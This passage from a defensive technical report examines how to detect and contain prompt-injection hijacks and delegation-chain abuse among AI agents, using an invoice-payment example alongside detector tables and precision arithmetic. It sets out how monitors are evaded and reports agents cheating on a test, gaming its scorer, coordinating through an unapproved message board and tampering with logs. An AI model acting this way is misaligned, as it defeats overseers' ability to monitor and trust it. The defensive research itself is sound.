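The researchers then used the probe to trigger a warning. When its score passed a threshold, their software placed a short passage about injected instructions at the start of the model's reasoning. This reduced the success rate of the most difficult AgentDojo attacks from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B. Without an attack, Qwen3-8B completed 69.1% of its tasks, compared with 54.3% when it received the warning at every step. The probe was useful even though it detected exposures, because a false alarm added a warning to the model's reasoning without stopping the agent.

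It is less clear what the probes respond to. Dong and colleagues compared the probes' scores with the models' answers about 128 possible explanations. The general explanation, that a risk of prompt injection was present, was never the best match. For Qwen3-8B, the best match was that a tool output contained a directive about how the model should respond. This could cause false alarms in an invoice inbox, where honest emails are full of directives. The company would need to test a probe on its own harmless invoices, because a high AUROC on AgentDojo doesn't guarantee a low false-positive rate on them.

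Hidden states and attention weights are available to a model's developer and to companies that run open models themselves. Customers who use a closed model through a provider usually receive neither, and may not receive the written reasoning. Dong and colleagues suggest having a small open model read the other model's trace, then applying a probe to the small model's hidden states. On traces from other open models, this worked about as well as each model's own probe. But the method measures how the small model processes the text, so it is closer to an input classifier than to a measurement of the agent's own hidden states.

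### What would fire on the invoice email

The part of the invoice attack that involves only one agent ends when the orchestrator gives the finance sub-agent the task of paying a supplier already in the ledger. The detector responses in the table are predictions based on how each detector works, because none of the researchers tested this case. Detecting the payment itself would require signals that connect the two agents.

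| Signal | When it could fire | Would it fire? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input classifier | When the email enters the context | Doubtful | The text contains no open command to override instructions |
| AgentWatcher | When the orchestrator proposes the handover | Probably | The email asks for an action outside the summary, unless a rule exempts suppliers' instructions |
| AlignmentCheck | When the orchestrator plans or proposes the handover | Probably | A payment does not serve a request for a summary |
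| Comparison with an authorised plan | When the orchestrator proposes the handover | Very likely | The plan contains a mail search and no payment task |
| Unusual tools or order | After the session | Doubtful | The orchestrator regularly uses the same tools in harmless sessions |
| Values that travel from untrusted text | When the orchestrator proposes the handover | Yes, if the software traces values through long emails | The amount comes from the email, but it may also do so when the user orders a payment |
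| MELON | When the orchestrator proposes the handover | Probably | The email could prompt the same call without the user's request |
| Fake tools and credentials | When the orchestrator uses one | No | The attack needs only real tools |
| Allowlist of suppliers | When the orchestrator proposes the handover | No | The company has already approved the supplier |
| Hidden-state probe | Just after the model reads the email | Probably, if the company runs an open model | The email contains a planted instruction, though the alarm would not show that the agent obeyed it |
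| Written reasoning | Before the orchestrator proposes the handover | Uncertain | The reasoning may treat the payment as routine and never mention a risk |

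## Signals of delegation-chain abuse

After the orchestrator hands over the payment task, detectors that watch a single agent can find little evidence of the attack. The finance sub-agent's log of the morning attack looks the same as its log of the payment the user ordered in the afternoon, and the orchestrator's log contains only a mail search and a delegated task, both within its permissions.

The abuse becomes visible when somebody compares log entries from different agents and sees that a request for a summary ended in a payment. Most authorization software doesn't make this comparison because, as Tallam explains, it decides each request independently. If an agent reads a confidential file and tries to send a message outside the company ten minutes later, the software has no natural way to block the message based on the earlier read.

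The company needs to monitor the graph of handovers, in which each point is a person, an agent or a tool, and each line is a request, a task, a reply or a tool call. Ten features of the graph can suggest abuse. Software can check five exactly, but the other five usually depend on a threshold or a judgement.

### Rules that compare recorded fields

| Signal | Raise an alarm if | Fields needed | Harmless event that also triggers it |
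|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation record | The links from an action do not lead back to a person's request | Action, earlier entry it serves, person who made the request | A monthly rent payment that someone scheduled before the company kept these records |
| Scope wider than the sender's | The receiver's scope includes something the sender could neither use nor pass on | Scopes of sender and receiver | The user approves a larger task by phone |
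| Token used from another workload | The program presenting a token is not the one that received it | Token identifier, program that received it, program presenting it | A hosting service restarts the agent under a new identity |
| Activity after the supervisor has ended | An agent acts on a task after its supervisor's session has closed | Task identifier, closing time, time of the action | A sub-agent finishes a long report that the user still wants |
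| Write to another agent's configuration or memory | The writer is neither the owner nor on the owner's list | File or memory store, owner, writer, hash before and after | A programmer asks one coding agent to set up another |

An exact check can show that a session broke a rule, but not that anyone attacked it. Some harmless violations will be common. For example, a company that starts keeping delegation records today will probably find many older scheduled jobs that have no record.

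*SentinelAgent* (Patil, 2026) describes a service that could apply several of these rules. To hand over a task, an agent must request a token from the service, because agents can't sign tokens themselves. The service checks that it recognizes the receiver, that the new scope lies within the old one and that the old token is still valid. It then signs a new token containing the hash of the previous one, so an auditor can trace any action back to a person.

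How soon the service can stop a sub-agent whose task has been cancelled depends on how often the sub-agent checks for cancellation. In Patil's design, an agent needs fresh permission before every high-risk action, such as a payment, so it cannot take one after its task is cancelled. For medium-risk actions, it checks only at intervals. If the interval is h minutes and the agent takes r actions a minute, it can take up to h × r actions after the cancellation. An agent that checks every five minutes and takes ten actions a minute could therefore take up to 50.

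Patil tested the system on 516 scenarios, 150 of them attacks. It caught every attack and raised no false alarms. The most effective exact check compared each call with a list of calls the task's scope permits, and caught 130 attacks on its own. But Patil wrote both the system and the scenarios, and designed each category of attack so that at least one check could catch it. The result is evidence that the software applies its rules correctly, not an estimate of how many real attacks would break those rules. Twenty of the attacks involved timing or reused tokens, such as a token presented after it had expired. A thief who uses a valid token from another machine may be harder to catch.

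### Rules that need a threshold or a judgement

| Signal | Raise an alarm if | Fields needed | Harmless event that also triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover between agents that never work together | The sender has no history of giving tasks to this receiver | Sender, receiver, past handovers | The company adds a new agent |
| Task that has drifted from the request | The task no longer serves what the user asked for | The request word for word, text of every later task | Checking a supplier's address as one step in paying an invoice |
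| Instruction arriving in a reply | A reply asks the supervisor to act, and its next calls go beyond its own task | Direction and text of each message, task it answers, supervisor's next calls | A sub-agent asks the supervisor to look up a missing order number in another system |
| Near-identical text in several agents | A passage from outside appears in more agents than a set number | Text, source, agent, time | A legal disclaimer at the foot of every email |
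| Run of refused calls | One chain collects more than a set number of refusals within a set time | Refused call, rule, agent, chain, time | An agent keeps retrying with an expired credential |

The rule about unfamiliar pairs becomes exact if the company lists which agents may work together. Without a list, the software needs a threshold for how much history makes a pair familiar. A threshold that suits agents exchanging tasks every hour would not work for two agents that exchange them only at the end of the financial year.

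Patil's service checks for drift with a small language model that checks whether a new task contradicts the original request. Without special training, the model caught 1.7% of malicious tasks. After training on 190 examples from government work, it caught 88.3%, but it also flagged 12.3% of harmless ones. The model tends to flag a change of topic as a contradiction, although legitimate jobs often include steps on different topics. A further rule cancels alarms about tasks that look routine. This removed the false alarms in Patil's tests, but it could let through malicious tasks that look routine.

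When Patil reworded malicious tasks to sound harmless, the drift check caught only 3 of 23. Sometimes the wording doesn't show whether a task is malicious. For example, a task to compare applicants' data with outside databases could be a search for fraud or unauthorized surveillance. The drift check therefore works best alongside an exact check on what the agent is allowed to do.

A remote agent's reply is suspicious mainly when the agent that reads it then does something the user didn't ask for. Remote agents often need to ask questions, so raising an alarm at every request in a reply would interrupt much ordinary work. In Unit 42's demonstration, the stronger clue was that the financial assistant bought shares after reading the replies, although the user had asked only for news.

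A hash finds exact copies of a passage but misses copies in which a model has changed a few words, as models often did in the AgentWorm trials. Software that compares wording or meaning can find more copies but also raises more false alarms. The company can reduce these by excluding text it expects to see everywhere, such as its own standing instructions.

Refusals need attention because they can reveal information. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) describes an agent that tries to read a protected file, infers from the refusal that the file exists, and mentions this in an email. None of the file's contents reach the email, so software that traces copied values finds no connection between the two. A series of attempts can show an attacker what the company protects.

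Chinaei's system records each refusal as a point in the graph and links it to the agent's next call. It cannot determine whether the refusal influenced that call, so it may flag a harmless one. The system blocked all three attacks in Chinaei's tests, while a simpler tracing system missed them all. Those tests covered only one agent. In a chain, five agents might each receive one refusal, so no single log would contain a run of refusals. The company would have to count refusals across the whole chain.

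### Two systems that represent the chain as a graph

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, call their graph Agent-BOM, after the "bill of materials" that lists the components of a piece of software. They define it as

B = (A, V, E, α),

where A is the set of agents, V the points, E the lines between them, and α the security details attached to each, such as whether the receiver could authenticate a message. Some points are lasting components, such as models, tools and stored memory. Others are steps in a particular run, including goals, decisions and actions. Agent-BOM has separate types of line for delegating a task, sending a message, replying and sharing memory.

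An audit starts at a suspicious point or line, traces backwards to its source and forwards to its effects, and then applies a set of conditions. For a message between agents, it searches backwards for something in the sender's activity that explains the message, and forwards for an action the receiver took because of it. It reports a violation only if the message is suspicious, has no legitimate origin and affected what the receiver did. This should reduce alarms about failed attacks.

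Li and colleagues tested Agent-BOM on four staged attacks in OpenClaw, with GPT-5 as the model. In one, an attacker altered the goal that a planning agent sent to another agent, and the altered goal spread to a third. In another, a malicious agent told a second agent to send emails without asking the user. The second agent saved this as the user's preference and acted on it in a later session. The researchers reconstructed the path of each attack, but they had staged the attacks and knew what to look for. They report no error rates, so the tests don't show how many harmless sessions the rules would flag. The graph also has gaps wherever the agents' software fails to record a step.

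He, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe a different system from Patil's, also called *SentinelAgent*. It starts with a graph of all the interactions the design permits, then builds a second graph from what the agents do. It checks the second graph at three levels: whether each agent keeps to its role, whether each message or call looks malicious, and whether a whole path matches a known form of attack. A language model generates a draft list of paths to treat as attacks, and security staff correct it. He, Wu and colleagues warn that flagging every unexpected path would cause many false positives.

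SentinelAgent was tested on two systems. The first was an email assistant with separate agents for sorting, summarising and answering messages. Hostile emails led it to forward a malicious link and to reveal the user's evening plans. Both attacks followed the same path through the agents as ordinary replies, so SentinelAgent could detect them only by examining the messages and the tool-call arguments. The invoice company has the same problem, because its morning and afternoon payments follow identical paths from the user to the bank.

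The second system was Magentic-One, Microsoft's general-purpose group of agents. A text file led its orchestrator to have another agent run a script that uploaded a private file to an outside server. The orchestrator asked the user for confirmation before the script ran, and the user agreed, so a recorded approval is weak evidence that a handover was safe.

These two case studies are the only tests He and colleagues report, and they give no error rates. Like AlignmentCheck, SentinelAgent relies on a language model that an attacker's text might mislead.

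### When an alarm would sound for the morning payment

In the log of the morning attack, the scope rule raises the first alarm at 09:02:31, when the orchestrator sends the task in entry 107. The payment follows three seconds later, so software that reads the logs overnight would raise the same alarm after the money had gone.

The scope rule would fire again at entry 109, because the task calls for one payment and the finance sub-agent's account can make any payment. But it would also fire there in the afternoon, since the account always has this scope. To avoid an alarm at every payment, the company should compare the task with the payment itself rather than with the account's permissions.

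The responses in the table are predictions from the rules, because nobody has tested them on this case. The third column shows whether Patil, Li, He, Chinaei and their colleagues report a measured error rate for each signal.

| Signal | Kind of check | Error rate measured? | Would it fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No delegation record | Exact | Only on the designer's scenarios | No, the links lead to the user's request |
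| Scope wider than the sender's | Exact | Only on the designer's scenarios | Yes, at the handover |
| Token used from another workload | Exact | No, only for reused tokens | No, the sub-agent uses its own credential |
| Activity after the supervisor has ended | Exact | Only on the designer's scenarios | Only if the user has already closed the session |
| Write to another agent's configuration or memory | Exact | No | No, any note goes into the orchestrator's own memory |
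| Agents that never work together | Exact with a list, otherwise statistical | No | No, these two often do |
| Task that has drifted | Statistical | Only on the designer's examples | Probably, at the handover |
| Instruction arriving in a reply | Statistical | No | No, the instruction travels in a task |
| Near-identical text in several agents | Statistical | No | Probably not, the sub-agent never receives the email |
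| Run of refused calls | Statistical | No | No, nothing refuses a call |

Only two signals are likely to fire, and both require the company to record the user's original request, not just the tasks. The remaining signals help detect other forms of abuse. For example, a thief who used the finance sub-agent's credential from another machine would create a payment that had no delegation record and came from the wrong workload.

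### Agents that communicate outside the record

All ten signals depend on the graph containing the relevant communication. In July 2026, a large group of agents communicated through an unapproved channel. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined how OpenAI's agents came to coordinate a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two investigators from METR, which evaluates AI systems, spent a total of six days at OpenAI working with a researcher from Redwood Research.

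METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) says the agents were in separate sandboxes, taking a test called ExploitGym. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat that worked throughout the test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring software accept their cheating.

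The attack on Hugging Face grew out of the agents' attempt to cheat on their own test. It was not an outsider's prompt injection, since nobody planted an instruction to attack Hugging Face in something the agents read. It also doesn't fit the usual pattern of delegation-chain abuse, in which an attacker exploits a handover. But it exposes a blind spot in monitoring for either attack. An auditor who graphed only approved handovers would have seen these agents as about 1,200 unconnected points.

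A company can reduce this blind spot by drawing a line between two agents whenever one writes to a place and the other reads from it, even without a task handover. Agent-BOM's lines for shared memory could represent this if the recorder captures both the write and the read. The rule would also connect agents that merely use the same project folder, so the company would need a list of places it expects agents to share. Patil leaves open the problems of hidden channels between agents and influence that passes from one chain to another without a formal handover.

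An auditor who records every channel may still miss part of what the agents communicate. Reid and colleagues list hiding messages inside ordinary-looking text as one way a group of agents could evade monitoring. The records may also be false. Greenblatt reports that the OpenAI agents tried to tamper with logs, and according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed. A graph built from such transcripts could contain handovers that never happened, which is another reason to keep the recorder out of the agents' reach.

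## Deciding how far to trust an alarm

The morning payment should set off at least one alarm, but some payments the user wanted will too. When an alarm sounds, the company needs to know how likely it is to be true, which depends on both how common hijackings are and how accurate the detector is.

### Why most alarms can be false

Four quantities are involved:

- Prevalence (π) is the share of all sessions that are hijacked.
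- Recall, or the detection rate (R), is the share of hijacked sessions that the detector flags.
- The false-positive rate (F) is the share of harmless sessions that it flags.
- Precision (P) is the share of its alarms that are true.

The first three determine precision:

P = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

AgentShield, Rassul and Rashid's system of traps, has a detection rate of 90.7% and an upper bound of 0.79% on its false-positive rate. If that bound is the true rate and 2% of 10,000 sessions are hijacked, AgentShield would flag 181 of the 200 hijacked sessions and 77 of the 9,800 harmless ones, so about 70% of its alarms would be true. If only 0.1% of the sessions are hijacked, it would flag 9 of the 10 hijacked sessions and 79 of the 9,990 harmless ones, so about 10% of its alarms would be true.

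The true figure could be even lower, because the bound comes from 485 runs of only 97 tasks, with no false alarms. If every repeat of a task gave the same result, the test would provide only 97 independent observations, and the upper bound on the false-alarm rate would be 3.8%.

| Prevalence | Precision if F = 0.79% | Precision if F = 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 73% |
| 2% | 70% | 33% |
| 1% | 54% | 19% |
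| 0.1% | 10% | 2% |

This problem is older than AI agents. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for systems that detect computer break-ins. Axelsson (2000) illustrated the problem with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive greatly outnumber the sick.

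Low precision matters less when there are few alarms. Suppose the invoice company runs 1,000 sessions a year and, as in the earlier estimate, 20 of them contain a hostile email with a 1% chance of hijacking the orchestrator. Prevalence would be 0.02%, and only about 2% of AgentShield's alarms would be true. But the company would get about eight false alarms a year, which somebody could easily check. A company with a million sessions a year would get about 7,900 false alarms.

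A detector that flags exposure to hostile emails would have much higher precision. In this example, 2% of sessions contain a hostile email, so with the same error rates its precision would be 70%. But only about one alarm in 140 would involve a hijacking.

### Tests in which attacks are common

Published tests seldom resemble this situation. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, October 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that examine agents' traces. Attacked or abnormal samples made up between 16% and 86% of every test set that also contained harmless ones. None of the evaluations varied that share, six included no test on data from a second source, and only one tried attackers who adapted to the detector. The audit was not a systematic review, so it may have missed better tests.

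The highest share, 86%, comes from Zavrak's study of tool calls. His best detector's recall and false-positive rate give a precision of 99% at that prevalence, but 21% at a prevalence of 2%.

Abbasi and colleagues then tested detectors on two benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 sessions that a language model generated, covering email, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. They also took recorded sessions from AgentDojo, 2,294 in which an attack had succeeded and 392 with no attack. They set the threshold for each detector they trained to flag 80% of the attacked sessions in the training data, then left it unchanged. AlignmentCheck, Meta's monitor that asks a language model whether each action serves the user's request, used its own decision rule.

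The table gives results on AgentDrift. AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks attacked sessions above harmless ones, so it doesn't depend on how common attacks are. The last two columns assume that 2% of sessions are attacked.

| What the detector used | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision | Alarms per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour, such as session length and number of tools | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% | 294 |
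| Behaviour and counts of each tool | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% | 203 |
| Behaviour and the order of tools | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% | 58 |
| Full text of every step | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0% | 100% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87.4% | 31.3% | 5.4% | 324 |

The detector with an AUROC of 0.879 would raise about twelve false alarms for every true one. Its precision also depended on which harmless sessions the test included. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless sessions but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacked ones. If 2% of sessions were attacked, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives. A vendor could triple the detector's reported precision by testing it on ordinary harmless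 sessions instead of hard negatives.

The near-perfect score for full text probably reflects how the benchmark data was generated. The token "2026" appeared in 74% of the harmless sessions in the training data but only 5% of the attacked ones. A detector can exploit such differences without learning anything about hijacking. Removing the digits hardly changed the score, because many other words also differed between the two groups.

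### Unfamiliar tools and unfamiliar data

Companies add tools over time, so Abbasi and colleagues tested how well detectors work when they don't recognise some of the tools, by masking a growing share of the tool names in AgentDrift's test sessions. With every name hidden, the AUROC of the detector that used the order of tools fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and that of the detector that used counts fell from 0.879 to 0.787. The detector that ignored tool names stayed at 0.830, which moved it from last of the three to first. The rankings began to change when about half the names were hidden.

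False alarms rose even more sharply. The detector that used the order of tools flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions at first and 73.7% once the tool names were hidden. It replaced every unknown tool with the same placeholder, which had never appeared in training, so its response to the placeholder was largely arbitrary. Hiding 20% of tool names at random during training kept the false-alarm rate between 5% and 7% without reducing accuracy on familiar tools. A similar test on recorded AgentDojo sessions did not consistently reverse the rankings, so the size of the effect may depend on the data.

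Detectors did worse when they were moved to a second benchmark. Those trained on AgentDrift had AUROCs of 0.473 to 0.520 on AgentDojo, which is no better than guessing. The same types of detector scored 0.741 to 0.996 when the researchers trained them on other AgentDojo tasks, so the task was learnable. The benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks and definitions of a successful attack, so the study can't establish which difference caused the failure.

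AlignmentCheck, which the researchers did not train on either benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with Llama 3.3. They gave it the user's request and the tool calls but none of the tools' results. It flagged 90.0% of hijacked sessions and 17.3% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions were hijacked, only 9.6% of its alarms would be true, despite the high AUROC.

With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the monitor flagged 88.3% of hijacked AgentDojo sessions and 3.8% of harmless ones. Its precision at the same prevalence was 32%, though the data are compatible with anything from 20% to 59%. On AgentDrift, the same monitor's precision was 5.4%. Even a strong commercial model therefore did not make the alarms dependable across benchmarks. However, the monitor with Sonnet flagged only 6.3% of the 4,987 failed AgentDojo attacks, so it ignored harmless exposures much better than a detector of planted text.

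These figures apply to AlignmentCheck's instructions with two models the researchers chose, not to Meta's product as companies deploy it. Meta had also evaluated the instructions on AgentDojo, so the 0.930 may be too high. AgentDrift is synthetic. The AgentDojo sessions came from models of 2024 and early 2025, and GPT-4o produced 81% of the hijacked ones. The attackers did not adapt to the detectors, and doing so would probably lower recall and precision further.

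### A classifier that suspected everything

The training data can also cause a detector to flag far too much harmless activity. Del Rosario (2025), in *Temporal Attack Pattern Detection in Multi-Agent AI Workflows*, trained a language model on 80,851 examples to recognise attacks that unfold over several steps. The model answered 74% of questions on a security test correctly, up from 43% before training. But when it classified 30 actual traces, it labelled 10 of the 15 harmless ones malicious, a false-positive rate of 66.7%, and the other five suspicious.

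The flagged traces included everyday work. When an agent queried a database, produced a PDF and emailed it, the model treated the sequence as data theft. It treated checking disk usage as an attempt to exhaust resources. Del Rosario attributes these errors to training data that was about 90% attack-related, which taught the model to associate any sequence of actions with a threat. Changing the model's instructions did not solve the problem.

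The model flagged 9 of the 15 malicious traces (60%), but it flagged harmless traces more often, so an alarm made a trace slightly less likely to be malicious. If 2% of traces were malicious, only 1.8% of its alarms would be true. Because the test included only 15 harmless traces, the actual false-positive rate could be anywhere from about 42% to 85%, but even 42% would make the alarms useless in ordinary operation.

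### Measuring false alarms on ordinary work

The invoice company can run a detector on its own harmless sessions to measure false alarms without waiting for an attack. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, did something similar with two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task without a model or an attack, so the tools' outputs were all harmless, and then ran fifteen input classifiers on those outputs.

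ProtectAI's classifier flagged only 1.2% of ordinary business emails but 30.1% of AgentDojo's tool results. If the software stopped a task whenever it flagged a result, it would stop 69.1% of the tasks, because most tasks need several results. As with repeated attack attempts, the chance of at least one false alarm in k independent results is

1 − (1 − F)ᵏ.

The formula gives 71% for AgentDojo's average of 3.5 results per task, close to what Liu measured. A classifier that flags 1% of results would interrupt about 40% of tasks that need 50 results. A company should therefore check whether a vendor's false-positive rate refers to texts, tool calls or whole sessions.

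Classifiers that raised many false alarms on one benchmark tended to do so on the other, but detection rates were much less consistent. The classifier PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA, a third benchmark, but only 2.1% on AgentDojo, with its threshold set to allow 1% false alarms on each. Its training data had included emails, tables and attacks from BIPIA. The larger version of Meta's PromptGuard 2 caught 69.4% of AgentDojo attacks at that false-alarm rate, although it had flagged only 1.1% of Rassul and Rashid's English attacks. A classifier's detection rate on a benchmark is therefore a poor predictor of how many attacks it will catch at a particular company.

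Developers also need to recheck the threshold whenever they retrain a detector. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained the same classifier five times from different random starting points, and the best thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904 on a scale from 0 to 1. One detector that performed almost perfectly on data like its training set still flagged about a third of harmless security-related prompts from public sources. Adding difficult harmless examples to the training data nearly eliminated false alarms on similar examples, but most of the false alarms on the public prompts remained. Shire and Kim chose these prompts as a stress test, so ordinary invoices would probably cause fewer false alarms.

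A company can work backwards from the precision it wants. Rearranging the formula gives the highest acceptable false-positive rate:

F = πR(1 − P) / [P(1 − π)]

If 0.1% of sessions are hijacked and the detector catches 90.7% of them, at least half the alarms will be true only if the false-alarm rate, F, is at most 0.09%. To be reasonably confident of that, the invoice company would need about 4,200 independent harmless sessions without a false alarm. At 1,000 sessions a year, collecting them would take more than four years, so the company should plan for low precision and keep count of its alarms.

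The sessions used for this test need to be separate from those used to choose the threshold. They should also include unusual but legitimate work, such as year-end accounting or processing the first invoice from a new supplier. An undetected hijacking in the sample will hardly affect the false-positive rate as long as hijackings are rare.

### Testing with attacks the detector has not met

Recall is harder to measure from ordinary work. If 0.1% of sessions are hijacked and the alarm catches 90% of those, only about one in 10,000 unflagged sessions is a missed hijacking, so an auditor could review thousands without finding one. The company therefore has to run its own attacks on a copy of the system that has no access to real money.

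A detector's training data should leave out some tasks and tools so that they can be used only for testing. Zavrak's graph detector with access to the text scored 0.992 when training and test sessions shared tasks, and 0.891 when they did not. In Abbasi and colleagues' tests on AgentDrift, new tasks made little difference because they used familiar tools, but new tools caused failures that separating the tasks alone would have missed. The invoice company could train a detector without any sessions that use the payment tool, then test it on those sessions.

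Testers also need to adapt their attacks to the detector. Rassul and Rashid gave attackers three levels of knowledge: that some defence exists, the names of the fake tools, and how every layer works. A company can use the same levels to learn how much its detector depends on secrecy. When Abbasi and colleagues changed one surface feature of the planted text, which any attacker controls, one detector's recall fell from 77% to 3%. They didn't check whether the altered attacks would still have hijacked an agent, so the drop measures the detector's fragility more than the danger.

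The company mainly cares about recall on successful attacks. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found no sign that two widely used detectors were better at catching the more effective attacks. Attacks they missed succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, compared with 37% to 46% for those they caught. The detectors missed 53% to 68% of the successful attacks, depending on the detector and the model under attack.

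A detector's recall is harder to measure when the model resists most attacks. When Rassul and Rashid tested AgentShield on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, fewer than 1% of the attacks succeeded, which left almost nothing to detect. A company with this problem can deliberately make a test agent carry out the planted instruction and check whether the detector flags the resulting action. This measures recall, but not how often the agent would obey an attacker.

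### Combining signals

Two weak detectors can be more useful than one, depending on how the company combines them. Suppose each catches 90% of hijacked sessions and flags 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. At a prevalence of 2%, the results would be:

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 90% | 5% | 27% |
| Alarm if either fires | 99% | 9.75% | 17% |
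| Alarm only if both fire | 81% | 0.25% | 87% |

Requiring both detectors to raise an alarm suits automatic blocking, while accepting an alarm from either suits choosing sessions for someone to review. The table applies only if the detectors are independent, but similar detectors make similar mistakes. In Abbasi and colleagues' AgentDojo test, AlignmentCheck's verdicts when run on Llama and on Claude agreed much more often than they would by chance (a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 1 is complete agreement). Asking two models the same question is therefore much less informative than getting two independent opinions.

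Combining detectors works better when they use different evidence. On the BIPIA benchmark, Liu found that a small classifier called Sheltron caught 87% of attacks that changed the answer to the user's own task, but only 16% of one class of attacks on code. A general language model asked to look for unwanted actions caught 1% of the first kind and 61% of the second. Both missed most attacks that asked for an unrelated task, so even a combination can miss many of them.

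Research on a related problem supports using different kinds of evidence. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested ways to find AI agents that employees had installed without approval. Two rules based only on behaviour flagged every ordinary program that behaved like an agent. A detector that also identified the software and the service it contacted flagged none of those programs and found every agent in most runs. The test covered only 12 artificial agents and 9 harmless workloads on one computer, and did not involve hijacking.

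For the morning payment, the company could combine the scope rule with AlignmentCheck. The scope rule can raise a false alarm when a delegation record is incomplete, and AlignmentCheck can raise one when it misclassifies a legitimate step. These causes are largely unrelated, so an alarm from both is much stronger evidence of an attack than an alarm from only one. But both checks depend on the recorded request, so neither would help much if that request was vague.

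### Blocking, asking a person or logging

An alarm doesn't have to be probably true to justify stopping an action. Let q be the chance that an alarm is true, L the loss if a hijacked action goes ahead, and B the cost of blocking a harmless one. If the company asks a person, each check costs c, and the person recognises a share r of the true alarms. The expected cost of each response to an alarm is:

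- block the action: (1 − q)B
- ask a person: c + q(1 − r)L
- only log it: qL

Suppose wrongly blocking an action costs €50 in delays and staff time, a check costs €5, and the person recognises 95% of true alarms. The table compares the €4,800 payment with a faulty summary that would cost €20 to correct. All the costs are illustrative guesses.

| Response | Payment, 10% of alarms true | Payment, 70% of alarms true | Summary, 10% of alarms true |
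|---|---|---|---|
| Block | €45 | €15 | €45 |
| Ask a person | €29 | €173 | €5.10 |
| Only log | €480 | €3,360 | €2 |

At a precision of 10%, asking someone to approve the payment costs least, even though nine alarms in ten are false. At 70%, blocking the payment costs less, because even a careful person occasionally approves a fraudulent one. For the summary, logging the alarm is enough. The company can therefore use the same detector with different thresholds and responses for different tools.

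The value of asking depends heavily on the reviewer. If reviewers see mostly false alarms and begin to approve actions without looking, r may fall. If r were 80% instead of 95%, asking about the payment would cost €101 per alarm when 10% of alarms are true, and blocking would be cheaper. Showing the reviewer the user's original request beside the proposed payment would make the check easier than asking only whether to continue.

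Blocking is a poor choice when a detector flags many harmless sessions. *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (2026) tested a detector of poisoned memories that relied on the order of an agent's operations, such as recalling a note before sending a message. It flagged 24.7% to 57.6% of harmless sessions, because agents also use their memories in normal work. If 1% of sessions were attacks, fewer than 4% of its alarms would be true, even if it caught 98% of the attacks. The paper concludes that this signal alone is not a workable basis for blocking. It suggests passing the alarms to a further check of the content or the agent's intent, but did not test one.

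The response also has to be one that is still possible when the alarm sounds. Abbasi and colleagues' detectors score complete sessions, so they could not have stopped the morning payment. The scope rule fires at the handover, so the company could set it to hold the task until the user confirms the payment. The company could then use the slower detectors to select other sessions for someone to read.

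## Tracing an alarm to its cause and stopping the damage

The scope rule's alarm comes only three seconds before the morning payment. The company now has to prevent further damage and find out what caused the payment. These aims can conflict, because restarting the agents or wiping their memory may destroy the evidence.

### The order of work

The company can serve both aims by working in this order:

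1. Stop consequential actions, such as payments, outgoing messages and changes to shared files, because it may be impossible to undo them.
2. Preserve the logs, the emails, and the agents' memory and settings, because later steps will change some of them.
3. Revoke authority down the whole chain, because sub-agents and queued jobs can continue without the orchestrator.
4. Find the text that started the incident, because another session could read it.
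5. Find what else read that text, because other agents and stored notes may carry its effects further.
6. Clean memory and configuration, once it is clear which parts the text reached.
7. Restore service in stages, starting with the least dangerous permissions.

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* recommends revoking credentials before preserving evidence. It also recommends blocking outgoing connections and making shared storage read-only at the start, since these measures work even when nobody knows where the hostile text is. Revoking credentials first is safer for a company that has no separate way to hold payments. If payments are reliably on hold, copying the records first does little harm.

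The hold has to be automatic. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for containing faults. In testing, 99% of its commands to the busiest site took effect within 2.3 seconds. Software that fast could have stopped the morning payment just in time, but a person reading the alarm would have been too slow.

### Why stopping one agent is not enough

The finance sub-agent still has its task after the orchestrator's session is closed. Reid and colleagues recommend that shutting down an orchestrator also shut down its sub-agents, and that every agent have a time limit in case the shutdown signal fails.

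Stop controls may not work as expected. Khan (2026) tested six agent frameworks in *Stop Means Stop*. In five of them, if an agent started two actions in the same step and only one needed approval, the framework paused that action and carried out the other. By the time a person rejected the paused action, the other could already have done damage. Khan also found actions that took effect after the software had reported a cancellation or a timeout.

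In tests with live models, an action took effect during an approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs. On more natural customer-service tasks, the models made changes one at a time, so the problem rarely arose, but an injection could trigger it. Khan proposes a gate outside the framework that every action must pass through. The gate blocked all the measured violations, but it cannot stop an action that bypasses it.

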